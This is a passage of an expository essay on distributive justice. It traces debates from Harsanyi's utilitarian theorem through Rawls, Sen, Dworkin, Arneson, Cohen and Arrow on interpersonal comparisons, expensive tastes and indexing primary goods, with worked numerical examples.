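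Critics have questioned whether society should obey expected utility theory. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, and it is equally good to give it to Ann or to Ben. Then expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer, because it gives both a chance. The philosopher John Broome added another lottery, in which either both get a utility of 1 or both get 0. This lottery gives each person the same chance as the coin toss and also guarantees that they end up equal, but Harsanyi's assumptions imply that it is no better than the coin toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to construct a rule that ranks all of these options as the critics would like.

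The theorem also requires everyone to agree about probabilities. In *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, 2008), Broome points out that rational, well-informed people may disagree about how likely Scotland is to leave the United Kingdom, and that Harsanyi's assumptions then contradict one another if the Pareto condition also covers preferences that only some people have. Broome gives up the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects and keeps it for complete histories of the world, which involve no uncertainty. This seems reasonable, since Ann and Ben might both favour a bet only because each expects to win it. But Harsanyi's proof relies on the principle for lotteries, so a utilitarian who follows Broome must find another argument for adding up people's utilities.

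### How much does each person count?

Even if we accept every assumption, the theorem doesn't specify the weights. Suppose policy x gives Ann a utility of 10 and Ben 3, and policy y gives Ann 4 and Ben 10. With a weight of 1 for each, y wins by 14 to 13. Halving Ben's utilities to 1.5 and 5 doesn't change his preferences, even over lotteries, but his weight must then rise to 2 to keep the social ranking the same.

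| | Ann | Ben | Sum, weights 1 and 1 | Ben, halved | Sum, weights 1 and 1 | Sum, weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy x | 10 | 3 | 13 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 13 |
| Policy y | 4 | 10 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

We can't say whether Ben counts as much as Ann in this ranking, or twice as much, until we fix his scale. If we keep both weights at 1 after the halving, x wins, and the resulting ranking also satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

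Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a version of the theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Philippe Mongin that adds a condition treating people symmetrically, which makes the weights equal. In this version, the social ranking may depend on which utility functions represent people's preferences. The equal weights apply to whatever functions someone chooses, so those functions must already reflect how Ann's utility compares with Ben's.

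### Do these utilities measure well-being?

Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's utilities might not measure how well off people are, and John Weymark later made the objection precise. The expected utility axioms only restrict how a person ranks lotteries, so they don't imply that the function we use to calculate expected utility also measures well-being. In an example from Fleurbaey and colleagues, each person's well-being is the cube of the utility that Harsanyi would use, so society adds up the cube roots of people's well-being.

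Suppose one outcome gives Ann 8 units of well-being and Ben 27, and another gives Ann 0 and Ben 64. The cube roots sum to 5 in the first outcome and 4 in the second, so Harsanyi's formula favours the first. A utilitarian about well-being would choose the second, because total well-being is 64 there and only 35 in the first. In this case, Harsanyi's formula gives priority to the worse off, as a prioritarian would. Ann and Ben would also have to be very cautious about their own well-being, since each would rather have 9 units for certain than a coin toss between 0 and 64.

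Harsanyi answered that differences in these utilities have a meaning in behaviour. For any person, U(A′) − U(A) is greater than U(B′) − U(B) exactly when that person prefers a coin toss between A′ and B to one between B′ and A. We can therefore learn about such differences from choices, but this doesn't show that they are differences in well-being, because someone might turn down a gamble out of caution.

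Broome's chapter has a better reply to Sen's objection. He compares expected utility to a pair of scales. If one chance of a gain exactly balances two chances of a loss, it is natural to call the gain twice as large as the loss. We could measure weight by the square of pounds, but then two objects that each measure 1 would not balance an object that measures 2, and nobody has a reason to prefer that. Sen's objection assumes that we already have another measure of well-being that could show expected utility to be wrong, and Broome doubts that we do. His reply will not persuade someone who thinks pleasure is measurable, but someone who wants to base well-being on preferences alone has no obvious alternative. However, the reply concerns only the scale within one life, and Broome thinks the serious problem is comparing one person with another.

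### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had proposed a way to make these comparisons in 1953. He imagined an observer who has to choose between outcomes x and y with an equal chance of becoming each person in society. If she became Ben, she would have Ben's tastes as well as his circumstances. Harsanyi required her to rank the possible lives of each person as that person ranks them, which he called the principle of acceptance. If she also satisfies the expected utility axioms, she assigns a utility V(x, i) to being person i in outcome x, and prefers the outcome with the highest average, [V(x, 1) + … + V(x, n)]/n.

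The observer therefore supplies the scale that the aggregation theorem lacks. For example, she may be indifferent between being Ann under x and being Ben under y, and assign 10 to both. If she assigns 4 to being Ann under y and 3 to being Ben under x, the averages are 6.5 for x and 7 for y, so she chooses y. A second observer might assign the same numbers to Ann's lives, but 1.5 to being Ben under x and 5 to being Ben under y. She also respects Ben's preferences, but would much rather be Ann under x than Ben under y. Her averages are 5.75 for x and 4.5 for y, so she chooses x.

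Sen's objection also applies here. An observer's caution about risk affects her utilities, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very cautious observer can come arbitrarily close to maximin. John Rawls, who used a similar thought experiment behind a "veil of ignorance", rejected Harsanyi's use of expected utility altogether. But the two observers above disagree even though each adds up utilities as Harsanyi recommended. Harsanyi needed a reason why everyone in the observer's position would choose the same numbers.

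### Would everyone make the same comparisons?

An extended preference is a preference between lives, where each life includes a person's tastes. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives an example in which Makena has an ordinary preference for meat and Laurence has one for fish. Makena also has an extended preference if she would rather be herself, with her own tastes, eating meat than be Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish.

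Harsanyi argued that fully informed people would all have the same extended preferences. People's tastes differ because their genes, upbringing and experiences differ, but the same psychological laws should determine everyone's utility, so that Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ). Here Aᵢ is person i's resources, Rᵢ lists the personal characteristics that explain their tastes, and the function V is the same for everyone. Harsanyi thought that if two observers seem to disagree about which life is better, they haven't described the lives fully enough, and that the disagreement should disappear once they include the causes of each person's tastes.

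Broome replied in 1993 that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Greaves and Lederman explain his point with Olga, who values intellectual achievement above money, and Neil, who has the opposite priorities. Olga prefers an academic's life to a banker's. We can add to the description of the banker's life that the banker loves money because of certain genes and a certain childhood. Neil still wants that life, and Olga still doesn't, because her own genes and childhood have led her not to value it.

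The mistake is easier to see if we write P(life; causes) for the value that a person shaped by certain causes places on a life. Shared psychological laws make P the same function for everyone. Harsanyi's fuller description puts the banker's causes in the first argument, as part of the life being evaluated. But the second argument still contains Olga's causes when she evaluates that life and Neil's when he does, so the same function can give different values.

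Harsanyi also relied on what he called the similarity postulate, the assumption that other people's psychological reactions are much like our own once we have allowed for differences in taste, education and so on. He defended this as good scientific practice, since we shouldn't assume differences without evidence. Robert Sugden, in a chapter in the same volume as Broome's, accepts the postulate but denies that it is enough. Harsanyi wanted to compare his own utility from a new car with a friend's utility from a new sailboat by imagining that he had taken up sailing. Even if he imagines the friend's reaction perfectly, he still has to decide whether he would rather have that reaction or his own reaction to the car, and somebody else with the same information might decide differently. Sugden concludes that Harsanyi also needs the principle that every fully specified choice has a single rational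 answer, and he argues that Harsanyi gives no reason to believe it.

Harsanyi agreed with sceptics that we know little about V and will often get it wrong, but replied that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. He thought philosophers had exaggerated the difficulty of comparisons involving ordinary goods and misfortunes. He was less confident about people who claim to love an esoteric form of abstract art that did not move him, and admitted there may be no way to find out how much they really enjoy it. But he thought few moral or political decisions depend on such cases.

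This is a good reply to someone who says we can't see into other minds, but it doesn't settle what V measures. If V only has to reproduce people's preferences, any positive values of Edgeworth's multiplier k will do. V has a definite scale if it measures something like felt satisfaction, and Greaves and Lederman agree that Harsanyi sometimes writes as if V measures that. But he rejected the psychology behind hedonism as "completely outdated", and held that a person's own preferences are the final standard of what is good for them.

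### Later defences

Ken Binmore, an economist and game theorist, has tried to explain how people could reach the agreement that Harsanyi needed. In his theory, people copy the attitudes of those who do well in bargaining, so their comparisons of one another's preferences converge in the long run. Broome objects in his chapter that this would explain why people come to share certain comparisons but wouldn't show that the comparisons are right. The result is also unattractive, because people would come to treat the preferences of those with more bargaining power as stronger, and a utilitarian who used these comparisons would give the powerful the largest shares.

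Matthew Adler, in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* (2014), builds on Harsanyi's idea without requiring everyone to agree. He worried about what it could mean for Makena to prefer being Laurence, since she knows she can't be. As Greaves and Lederman report, he takes such a "preference" to be her judgement about whether she or Laurence would be better off. They object that this no longer derives well-being from preferences, because the judgement is already about well-being. They also think Adler didn't need this reinterpretation, because a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick, and Makena can likewise prefer being Laurence while knowing that she is Makena.

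So Greaves and Lederman think that extended preferences make sense, but they object that these can conflict with people's preferences about their own lives. Suppose Ann and Ben would each rather live in the city than in the country. Suppose also that everyone would rather be Ann in the country than Ben in the city, and rather be Ben in the country than Ann in the city. Each person's preferences are consistent. Ann, for instance, ranks being Ben in the country first, then being herself in the city, then being herself in the country, and being Ben in the city last.

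Ranking these four lives by how good they are leads to a contradiction. Ann is better off in the city than in the country, because she prefers it. Ann in the country is better off than Ben in the city, because everyone agrees. Ben is also better off in the city than in the country, because he prefers it. And Ben in the country is better off than Ann in the city, because everyone agrees. These comparisons form a cycle, which implies that each life is better than itself.

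Harsanyi's principle of acceptance would prevent this, because it would require Ann to adopt Ben's view of his own life. But if Olga can understand Neil's values perfectly and still not share them, it is unclear why rationality should require her to rank his possible lives as he does. Greaves and Lederman conclude that a theory of extended preferences must sometimes override people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many lives incomparable, or accept a strange circular connection between preferences and what is good. Even without this problem, somebody would have to combine different people's extended preferences into one ranking, which again raises difficulties like Arrow's.

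Giving up comparisons between people altogether would be hard. Greaves and Lederman begin a companion paper with the claim that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and by more than an extra scoop of ice cream benefits a child. They say any theory of well-being has to make sense of both comparisons. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, considers the view that all information about well-being comes from preferences refuted by this kind of point, since that view rules out comparisons between people. He thinks we need an account of what is good for people that doesn't start from what they prefer. Sugden doubts that people with different values could agree on such an account, and proposes comparing their economic opportunities instead, measured in money.

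## 1971 to 1989: Rawls, Sen and Dworkin on expensive tastes and fair shares

John Rawls thought that a theory of justice could do without a common scale of satisfaction. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed comparing what people have, such as their rights, opportunities and money, and letting them decide how to use it.

### Primary goods and the difference principle

Rawls called these things primary goods, which people need whatever else they want from life. He listed five kinds: basic liberties, such as freedom of thought; free movement and choice of occupation; the powers that come with positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that give people a sense of their own worth.

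Everyone is to have the same basic liberties. Social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they go with positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, a requirement called the difference principle. Liberty has priority over opportunity, and opportunity over the difference principle, so a society may not give up freedom of thought for higher incomes.

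Suppose that three economic systems all respect these priorities. The first gives both the unskilled and the skilled an income of 50, the second gives them 60 and 100, and the third gives them 55 and 140. Under the difference principle, the second system is best because the unskilled have the most. Its gap of 40 is justified because the unskilled would get only 50 in the equal system. Harsanyi objected that absolute priority for the worst-off could have extreme consequences, perhaps even civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that economists have often used maximin to design taxes without extreme results, since the rich would work less if taxes were too high.

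Many economists took the difference principle to be maximin applied to utilities, but Sen (1979) remarks in *Equality of What?* that Rawls doesn't hold that view. Rawls defines the worst-off as the people with the lowest index of primary goods over a whole life. Richard Arneson explains in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice* that once everyone has the same basic liberties, Rawls uses income and wealth as a rough proxy for the rest of the index.

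The two readings give different results for Carla, who enjoys only imported fish. If Carla is the least satisfied person in society, maximin applied to utilities gives her more money. The difference principle gives her nothing extra, because she has as much income as Ann. Both rules can help Eli, whose low skill leaves him with less income. But the difference principle does nothing for Dev, who has the same income as Ann and spends a third of it on medicine.

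### Why Rawls held people responsible for their tastes

Kenneth Arrow raised both of these cases in a 1973 review of Rawls's book. Rawls answered in a 1982 essay, where he imagined one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He accepted that equal incomes would leave them unequally satisfied, but denied that this was unfair. He argued that adults have some part in forming their tastes and can revise them to suit the income they can expect. The person who eats beans has presumably done so, and it would be unfair to give him less now to spare someone else the results of poor foresight or self-discipline.

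Rawls described this as a division of responsibility. Society provides the liberties, the opportunities and a fair share of the other primary goods, and citizens adjust their aims to what they can expect. Wanting something badly doesn't entitle someone to it, just as holding a conviction strongly doesn't show that it is true. Religious toleration already works this way, since the state doesn't weigh how strongly one group objects to another's worship.

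Rawls also rejected the common scale that Harsanyi wanted, because he thought that people who agreed on one ranking of all possible lives, tastes included, would have to regard their own commitments as adjustable. If another set of values would place Ann higher, she would have reason to adopt it, even if that meant giving up her friends or her faith. He called such people "bare persons". He thought that in a free society some people will devote themselves to the quiet contemplation of nature and others to risk and competition, and they will have no shared standard for judging whose life goes better. They can still agree that both groups need liberties and an income.

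Rawls said that holding people responsible for their tastes is plausible only if they can revise them. Someone who took up wine at forty can more plausibly do so than someone who has eaten nothing but fish since childhood. Rawls also set aside special health needs because he thought a theory should first deal with citizens whose capacities fall within a normal range. He still needed weights to combine several primary goods into one index, and those weights can conflict with people's own preferences.

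### Sen's disabled person

In his lecture, Sen tests three rules on the same pair of people. One is disabled and gets half as much utility from any income as the other, whom Sen calls a pleasure-wizard. The gap is the same as in the earlier example of Ann and Ben sharing 100 coins, so we can reuse its numbers and give the disabled person a utility of √m and the pleasure-wizard 2√m, where m is income.

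| Rule | Coins for the disabled person | Coins for the pleasure-wizard | Disabled person's utility | Pleasure-wizard's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| Equal incomes | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| Equal utilities | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

Maximizing the sum of utilities leaves the disabled person doubly worse off, with less income and less utility from each coin. This is Edgeworth's rule of giving more to those with a greater capacity for pleasure. Equalizing utility, which is also the leximin solution here, reverses the shares. The difference principle gives both people 50 because it doesn't take the disability into account.

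Sen acknowledges that a disability can make extra money more useful rather than less, in which case the utilitarian sum favours the disabled person. He doesn't claim that need must always outweigh efficiency, because a rule that gives any weight to how badly off someone is overall already departs from the sum. He also assumes that the utilities describe something real about the two people. If an analyst chose the scale to express how much each person's gains ought to matter, the disabled person's gains could get a higher score, and the problem would disappear. Sen thinks few people would object to this kind of utilitarianism, because it has so little content.

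Equal utility gives the disabled person more in this example, which looks humane, but only because he gets half as much utility from money. If Carla gets half as much because she enjoys nothing but imported fish, the calculation is the same, and she also gets 80 coins. Most people would want to give the disabled person more than half and Carla half, but none of the three rules can do that.

Sen also objects that leximin ignores how much people gain or lose. It ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above utilities of 10 and 1, just as it ranks them above 4 and 1. He reports a proof that the problem can't be limited by giving a worse-off person priority over only one better-off person at a time. For example, if three people have utilities of 1, 10 and 10, moving to 2, 5 and 10 counts as an improvement because it affects only two people and helps the worse-off one. Moving from there to 3, 5 and 5 is an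 improvement for the same reason. By transitivity, the last outcome is better than the first, although one person has gained 2 and two people have lost 5 each. With more such steps, one person's small gain can outweigh the losses of a million others.

### Basic capabilities and adapted desires

Sen calls it a kind of fetishism to judge people's advantage by their goods alone, because advantage depends on what the goods do for them. An ordinary bicycle lets Ann get to work but is no use to someone who can't walk. People also differ in health, body size, working conditions and the climate they live in, so a method that ignores such differences misjudges the advantage of many people besides those with severe disabilities.

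Going back to utility doesn't solve these cases, although utility does reflect what goods do for people. A disabled person may be as satisfied as anyone else because he has a cheerful disposition, has learned to expect little, or believes he will be rewarded in an afterlife. Maximizing total utility would still give him less, since an extra coin adds little to his utility, and equalizing utility would no longer give him more, even though he still can't get around.

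Low expectations can have the same effect on large groups. Prospect's review of Ronald Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue* cites Sen's point that men are generally brought up to expect more from life than women, so men need more resources to be equally satisfied. Suppose a person's satisfaction is their income divided by the income they were raised to expect. If a woman expects 40 coins and a man expects 60, equalizing their satisfaction means giving her 40 of 100 coins and him 60, which preserves the inequality that shaped their expectations.

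People with expensive tastes seem to have too large a claim because they are hard to please, while people with these adapted desires seem to have too small a claim because they are easy to please. In both cases, satisfaction seems to be poor evidence of what anyone is owed.

Sen proposed comparing people's basic capabilities, meaning their ability to move about, get enough to eat, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. This explains why the contented disabled person has a claim and Carla doesn't, provided she can live on other food. Rawls wrote in 1982 that the idea might be an essential complement to primary goods in matters of health.

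However, capabilities need weights too. If one person can walk but can't read, and another can read but can't walk, somebody has to decide who is worse off. Sen admits that this problem is serious and that the weights will vary between cultures. People's own preferences can settle the comparisons on which they broadly agree, and he would leave the rest to established conventions. So his proposal is most useful for basic needs, and less useful when two healthy, well-fed people differ only in what they want.

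### Dworkin's case against equal welfare

Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981) starts with a wealthy man writing his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one hopes for a career in politics, one is a poet with modest needs, and one is a sculptor who works in costly materials. To give them equal welfare, he has to leave them different amounts. But if he wants them to have equal resources, and they are already about equally rich, he may well divide his money equally.

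Dworkin sees why equal welfare is attractive, since resources seem valuable only because of what they do for people's lives, and equal welfare seems to explain why the blind child should get more. But most people don't think the playboy should get more, and they are unsure about the politician and the sculptor. One could make an exception to equal welfare for certain tastes, or remove only the differences in welfare that come from disabilities. Either way, something other than welfare has to explain which differences count.

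Dworkin then asks what welfare is. One view is that it is success in getting what one wants. But some wants are about other people's shares, and a racist who is upset that his neighbours have as much as he does surely has no claim to compensation. Other wants are about the world at large, and nobody owes money to a person who is disappointed that there is no life on Mars. That leaves what people want for their own lives. Some people set themselves harder goals than others, though, so making everyone equally successful could mean giving more money to the more ambitious.

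It would be better to ask how well each person's life goes overall, but that requires a standard of comparison. Anyone could regret not being a billionaire or not living to 300. Dworkin argued that a regret supports a claim only if it is reasonable, meaning that the person regrets lacking something a fair share would have provided. We would then need to know what a fair share is before we could tell whose welfare was too low.

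Another view defines welfare as enjoyment, in a broad sense that includes the experience of watching a harrowing play. People differ in how much they care about enjoyment. A scholar may willingly accept years of frustration to finish a book, and would not want the government to redistribute money so that she enjoys life as much as everyone else.

Dworkin's best-known example is Louis, who has as much enjoyment as everyone else and sets out to acquire a taste for fine wine and plovers' eggs. Suppose he has 50 coins and his utility from m coins is 2√m, which gives him about 14.1. If the new taste halves his utility from any income, he needs 200 coins to get back to that level. In a large society that guarantees equal welfare, the others have to give him nearly 150 coins, which leaves all of them slightly worse off. It is hard to see why they should pay for a project that Louis chose.

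### An auction for castaways

In the second part of the essay, also from 1981, Dworkin explains how to equalise resources among people with different tastes. He imagines castaways on an uninhabited island with plenty of goods and no previous owners. A division is equal only if it passes what he calls the envy test, which requires that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own.

A division can pass the envy test and still be unfair. Someone could trade everything on the island for wine and plovers' eggs and hand out identical bundles. Nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle, but a castaway who hates both could fairly complain that other goods would have suited him better. Dworkin therefore gives everyone the same number of clamshells to use as money and holds an auction. Any castaway can ask for a new item to go on sale or for a lot to be split. The auctioneer adjusts the prices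 until each lot has exactly one buyer, and repeats the process until nobody wants another round. The result passes the envy test because anyone could have bought any other person's bundle with the same number of shells. This is the equal-budget allocation from the fruit example.

The price a person pays for something depends on how much other people want it. Suppose there are ten fish and twenty melons, and that Carla, Fay and Gus have ten shells each. Carla and Fay want only fish, and Gus wants only melons. The fish sell for two shells each, so Carla and Fay get five each, and Gus gets all twenty melons. If Fay wanted only melons, the fish would sell for one shell each, Carla would get all ten, and Fay and Gus would get ten melons each. Dworkin considers the price Carla pays the right measure of what her way of life takes from others. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality*, a set of course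 notes, gives the example of a Manhattan flat that is worth as much as a farm because of how much other people would pay for each.

Many divisions can pass the envy test. When Ann and Ben share ten apples and ten pears, any division that gives Ann between 6⅔ and ten apples and Ben everything else passes. With fewer than 6⅔ apples, Ann would prefer Ben's bundle. Equal budgets and equal fractions both pass. The auction selects the division where Ann has ten apples, but Ben could ask why equality requires this one when others pass the same test and suit him better. The auction can also have more than one possible result. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) describes two people who pass the envy test under either of two price lists but are much more satisfied under one than the other. Dworkin's theory gives no basis for judging which list is fairer.

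### Insurance against bad luck

Giving people equal numbers of clamshells to bid with in Dworkin's auction doesn't make them equal if one of them is blind. Dworkin distinguishes option luck, the outcome of a gamble someone chose to take, from brute luck, which is all other luck. A farmer who plants a risky crop and loses it has bad option luck, and she has no complaint against a neighbour who planted a safer one. If a meteorite hits her, that is bad brute luck. Where insurance is available, it turns brute luck into option luck, because people can choose how much of the risk to bear.

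As Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) points out, someone who is blind from birth can't do this, because an insurer who knows about the blindness would charge more than the cost of care. Dworkin's solution is to imagine the policy that people would have bought beforehand:

1. Everyone has the same number of shells and knows their own tastes and ambitions.
2. Everyone knows how common blindness is, and believes that they are as likely as anyone else to be blind.
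3. We estimate how much cover the average person would buy.
4. The government collects the premium from everyone as a tax, and pays the cover to people who are in fact blind.

If one person in a hundred is blind and the average person would buy 30,000 dollars of insurance cover, the tax is 300 dollars a head before running costs.

Dworkin treats a lack of earning power in a similar way. He rejects auctioning the castaways' talents along with the fish, because everyone would then have to buy their own free time at the price that others would pay for their work. If a surgeon could earn 50 shells an hour and Eli could earn 10, an hour off would cost her five times as much as it cost him. Dworkin calls this the slavery of the talented, and says that it fails the envy test because the surgeon would prefer Eli's position. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes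 this and argues that his alternative leaves the untalented with less than equality requires.

Dworkin's alternative is insurance against turning out to have low earning power. He expected people to buy only moderate cover. A policy that guaranteed a film star's income would have enormous premiums because almost everyone would collect on it, and the few people with such talent would have to work as much as they could to pay them. The result resembles an income tax that pays for a minimum income. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) gives Dworkin's overall aim in his own terms as a distribution that is "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". Eli may have less because he chose to work less, but not because he was born with less skill.

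### Roemer's objection

The economist John Roemer noticed in the 1980s that this insurance can make disabled people pay. To apply it to Sen's example, suppose that two people have 50 coins each, and that each has an even chance of being disabled, with a utility of √m from m coins, or of being the pleasure-wizard, with a utility of 2√m. At fair prices, they can give up any number of coins in one case to receive the same number in the other. If they maximise expected utility, they choose 20 coins for the disabled person and 80 for the pleasure-wizard, so the policy takes 30 coins from the person who turns out to be disabled.

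These shares also give the highest sum of utilities, for the same reason. Someone who insures to maximise expected utility wants money wherever it will add the most utility, and it adds less if she is disabled. So a device meant to compensate people for bad luck can reproduce the utilitarian result that Sen objected to.

How well insurance works depends on the disability. Suppose the disabled person has to spend 30 coins on medicine before any money does him good, so his utility is √(m − 30), while the other person's is √m. The best policy gives the disabled person 65 coins and the other 35, which leaves them equally well off. Insurance works well for Dev, who has an extra expense, but badly for someone whose condition makes money less useful. A defender of Dworkin can point out that many disabilities add expenses, and often reduce earnings as well. But an egalitarian would hardly want to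 take money from people whose condition makes it less useful to them, since they may be the worst-off of all.

Dworkin could also deny that people buy insurance only to maximise expected utility, since they may want to avoid disaster. But then the amount of compensation depends on people's attitudes to risk, as did the judgements of Harsanyi's impartial observer.

### Arneson and Cohen: chosen and unchosen tastes

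In 1989 two philosophers argued that Dworkin was wrong about which disadvantages people should be compensated for. Dowding observes in *Externalism, Expensive Tastes, Equality* that Dworkin and Sen used expensive tastes to argue against equalising welfare, while G. A. Cohen and Sen used them to argue against equalising resources.

Richard Arneson proposed equality of opportunity for welfare. In his account, each person starts adult life facing a tree of possible choices, and each path through it leads to some expected level of welfare. People have equal opportunities if their trees offer equally good prospects and they are equally able to see and follow the branches. Suppose Louis and Ben can each choose between cheap tastes, which would give them a welfare of 10, and expensive ones, which would give them 6. If Louis chooses the expensive tastes, he has no claim to compensation. But if Carla's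 upbringing left her only the branch that leads to 6, she does have a claim, even though her income is the same as theirs.

This answers the case of Louis while still comparing people's welfare. Arneson measured welfare by the preferences people would have after careful thought with full information, which also helps with desires that have adapted to hardship. In practice, it would be hard to find out which of Carla's tastes she could have avoided.

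Cohen thought that egalitarians should compensate people for disadvantages they are not responsible for, whether in resources or in welfare. He compared Fred, who loves fishing, with Paul, who loves photography and hates fishing. Fishing is cheap and photography is expensive, so with equal incomes Fred can enjoy himself and Paul can't. If Paul didn't choose his taste and can't get rid of it, Cohen saw this as bad luck that egalitarians should correct. He also described a man who can move his arms well but is in severe pain afterwards. The man lacks no ability, so his claim to medicine seems to rest on the pain.

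The fish auction supports Cohen's case. Carla got ten fish when Fay liked melons and five when Fay liked fish. Carla's taste and choices were the same both times, so her loss of five fish looks like brute luck.

Cohen also thought Rawls was inconsistent. Rawls denied that people deserve more for making an effort, because their willingness to try depends so much on family and circumstances. The same is true of their tastes, so it is unclear why they should bear the full cost of them.

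### Dworkin's answer

Dworkin replied that people don't regard their tastes as bad luck. Paul doesn't experience his love of photography as something that happened to him, like a bad back. He thinks photography is worth doing, and he wouldn't take a pill that made him prefer fishing. It would be strange for him to ask for compensation for a taste he is glad to have. But someone who wishes he could be rid of a craving or an obsession may treat it as a handicap, and Dworkin would let him insure against it.

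Cohen later answered that Paul's complaint is about the price of cameras. Paul can be glad to love photography and still be sorry that it costs so much. Dworkin did not accept that prices could be bad luck in this sense. In his view, what other people want helps determine what a fair share is, so it can't also be an unfairness that the fair share must correct. If Carla received extra shells because Fay also likes fish, Fay could claim extra shells because Carla likes fish.

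This last point seems right about Carla and Fay, who have the same taste and face the same price. It is less convincing as a reply to Paul, who compares himself not with other photographers but with Fred, who has the same income and can afford to do what he loves. Dworkin has to say that this comparison is irrelevant to justice, which Cohen denies.

Dworkin had another argument, which also applies to Arneson. Louis chose to cultivate expensive tastes because he admired refined people, but he didn't choose to admire them. If people deserve compensation for whatever follows from things they didn't choose, Louis deserves it too, and the view becomes plain equality of welfare. Arneson and Cohen can avoid this only by explaining how people can be responsible for a choice without being responsible for the values behind it. Dworkin's theory also relies on an answer to this hard question, because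 it lets people with different values end up with different amounts of money.

### What a welfarist can say

Kaplow (2020), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, lists Dworkin, Rawls, Arneson and T. M. Scanlon among the philosophers whose theories make use of expensive tastes. But the expensive-tastes objection is to equal welfare, which many welfarists don't seek. In the table above, the utilitarian sum gives only 20 coins to the person who gets less from money, so it would hardly favor Carla.

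One rule between maximizing the sum of utilities and equalizing them is to maximize the sum of their logarithms, which splits the 100 coins equally. The logarithm of 2√m is log 2 + ½ log m, so a person's multiplier only adds a constant and doesn't affect the best division. A welfarist can therefore recommend the same equal incomes as Rawls in this example, but she still can't give the disabled person more than Carla when their utilities are the same.

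She might agree with Dworkin about Louis but draw a different conclusion. On the numbers above, Louis gains nothing from his new taste, since even full compensation only returns him to 14.1. He must have had some other reason to want it, presumably that he thinks a refined life is better. If he is right, or if we respect his own view of what is good for him, a measure that ranks his new life below his old one at the same income leaves something out, and his taste may be less expensive than it looked.

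If we accept this reply and raise the score of everyone who thinks well of their own tastes, we have to decide by how much, and we can't work that out from their preference orderings. Adapted desires raise a similar problem. A welfarist can replace a deprived person's actual preferences with the ones she would have had in better conditions, but someone has to determine what those are, and she may not recognise them as hers.

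The dispute also assumes that we can tell who has an expensive taste. To say that Carla needs more money than Ann to be equally satisfied, we need a common scale for their satisfactions, and Robbins's objection applies here too. Someone who thinks satisfaction is real and measurable can say that one scale is correct. Otherwise we have to choose a scale, and we can choose one on which people with equal shares of resources count as equally well off, so that a taste for fish can't raise or lower anyone's claim. Economists who wanted to keep both fair shares and people's own preferences later turned this idea into formal rules.

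## 1973 to 2003: why one measure of resources for everyone conflicts with unanimous preference

Rawls listed several primary goods, so we have to combine them into one index to find out who is worst off. Suppose one group of workers earns 50 and has 20 points of authority over how it does its work, and another group earns 40 and has 32 points. If a point of authority counts as much as a unit of income, the first group is worse off, with 70 against 72. If it counts half as much, the second group is worse off, with 56 against 60. Which group the difference principle favours therefore depends on the weights.

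### The index problem

In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow (1973) argued that choosing the weights for Rawls's primary goods is "in principle as difficult as the problem of interpersonal comparability". His example is a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If Rawls leaves health off his list of primary goods, he has to call this person as well off as anyone else with the same income. If he adds health, he has to say how much income makes up for how much illness, and people will disagree about that. With only one primary good there would be nothing to weigh, but then utilitarians could use the same good to compare people's utilities.

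Rawls avoided some of the weighing by giving basic liberties absolute priority. Arrow notes that if each person would refuse any amount of money for a loss of liberty, this makes nobody worse off, and the utilitarian sum would give liberty priority too. For the remaining goods, Rawls admitted that we must rely on our "intuitive capacities". In *The Indexing Problem Part One*, Wolff (2013) calls Rawls's treatment of the problem arbitrary in the extreme. In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, Gibbard (1979) complains that Rawls does not adequately explain how to build the index his principle depends on.

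If everyone were willing to trade one good for another at the same rates, we could take the weights from those rates. But suppose Ann finds a kilo of rice as good as two kilos of beans, while Bob finds a kilo of beans as good as two kilos of rice. If x is the number of kilos of rice and y the number of kilos of beans, 2x + y describes Ann's preferences and x + 2y describes Bob's. Each of them has ten kilos of rice and ten of beans. A trader offers Ann two kilos of rice for three of beans, and offers Bob two kilos of beans for three of rice. Both accept, because each goes from 30 to 31 by their own formula, and the trader keeps a kilo of each good.

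Suppose the index gives rice a positive weight a and beans a positive weight b. Ann's index changes by 2a − 3b and Bob's by 2b − 3a. These changes add up to −(a + b), so at least one of them is negative. Ann and Bob started with equal indices, so the lower of the two falls. For any positive weights, then, the trade is a change for the worse under the difference principle applied to this index, although both of them wanted it.

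### A transfer principle without weights

Gibbard proposed a version of the difference principle that uses a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities instead of an index. A partial ordering can leave two people unranked when their prospects are hard to compare. For bundles of goods, the most cautious partial ordering ranks one person above another only if the first has at least as much of every good and more of some. For example, someone with more rice and more beans seems to have the larger share, whatever the two goods are worth.

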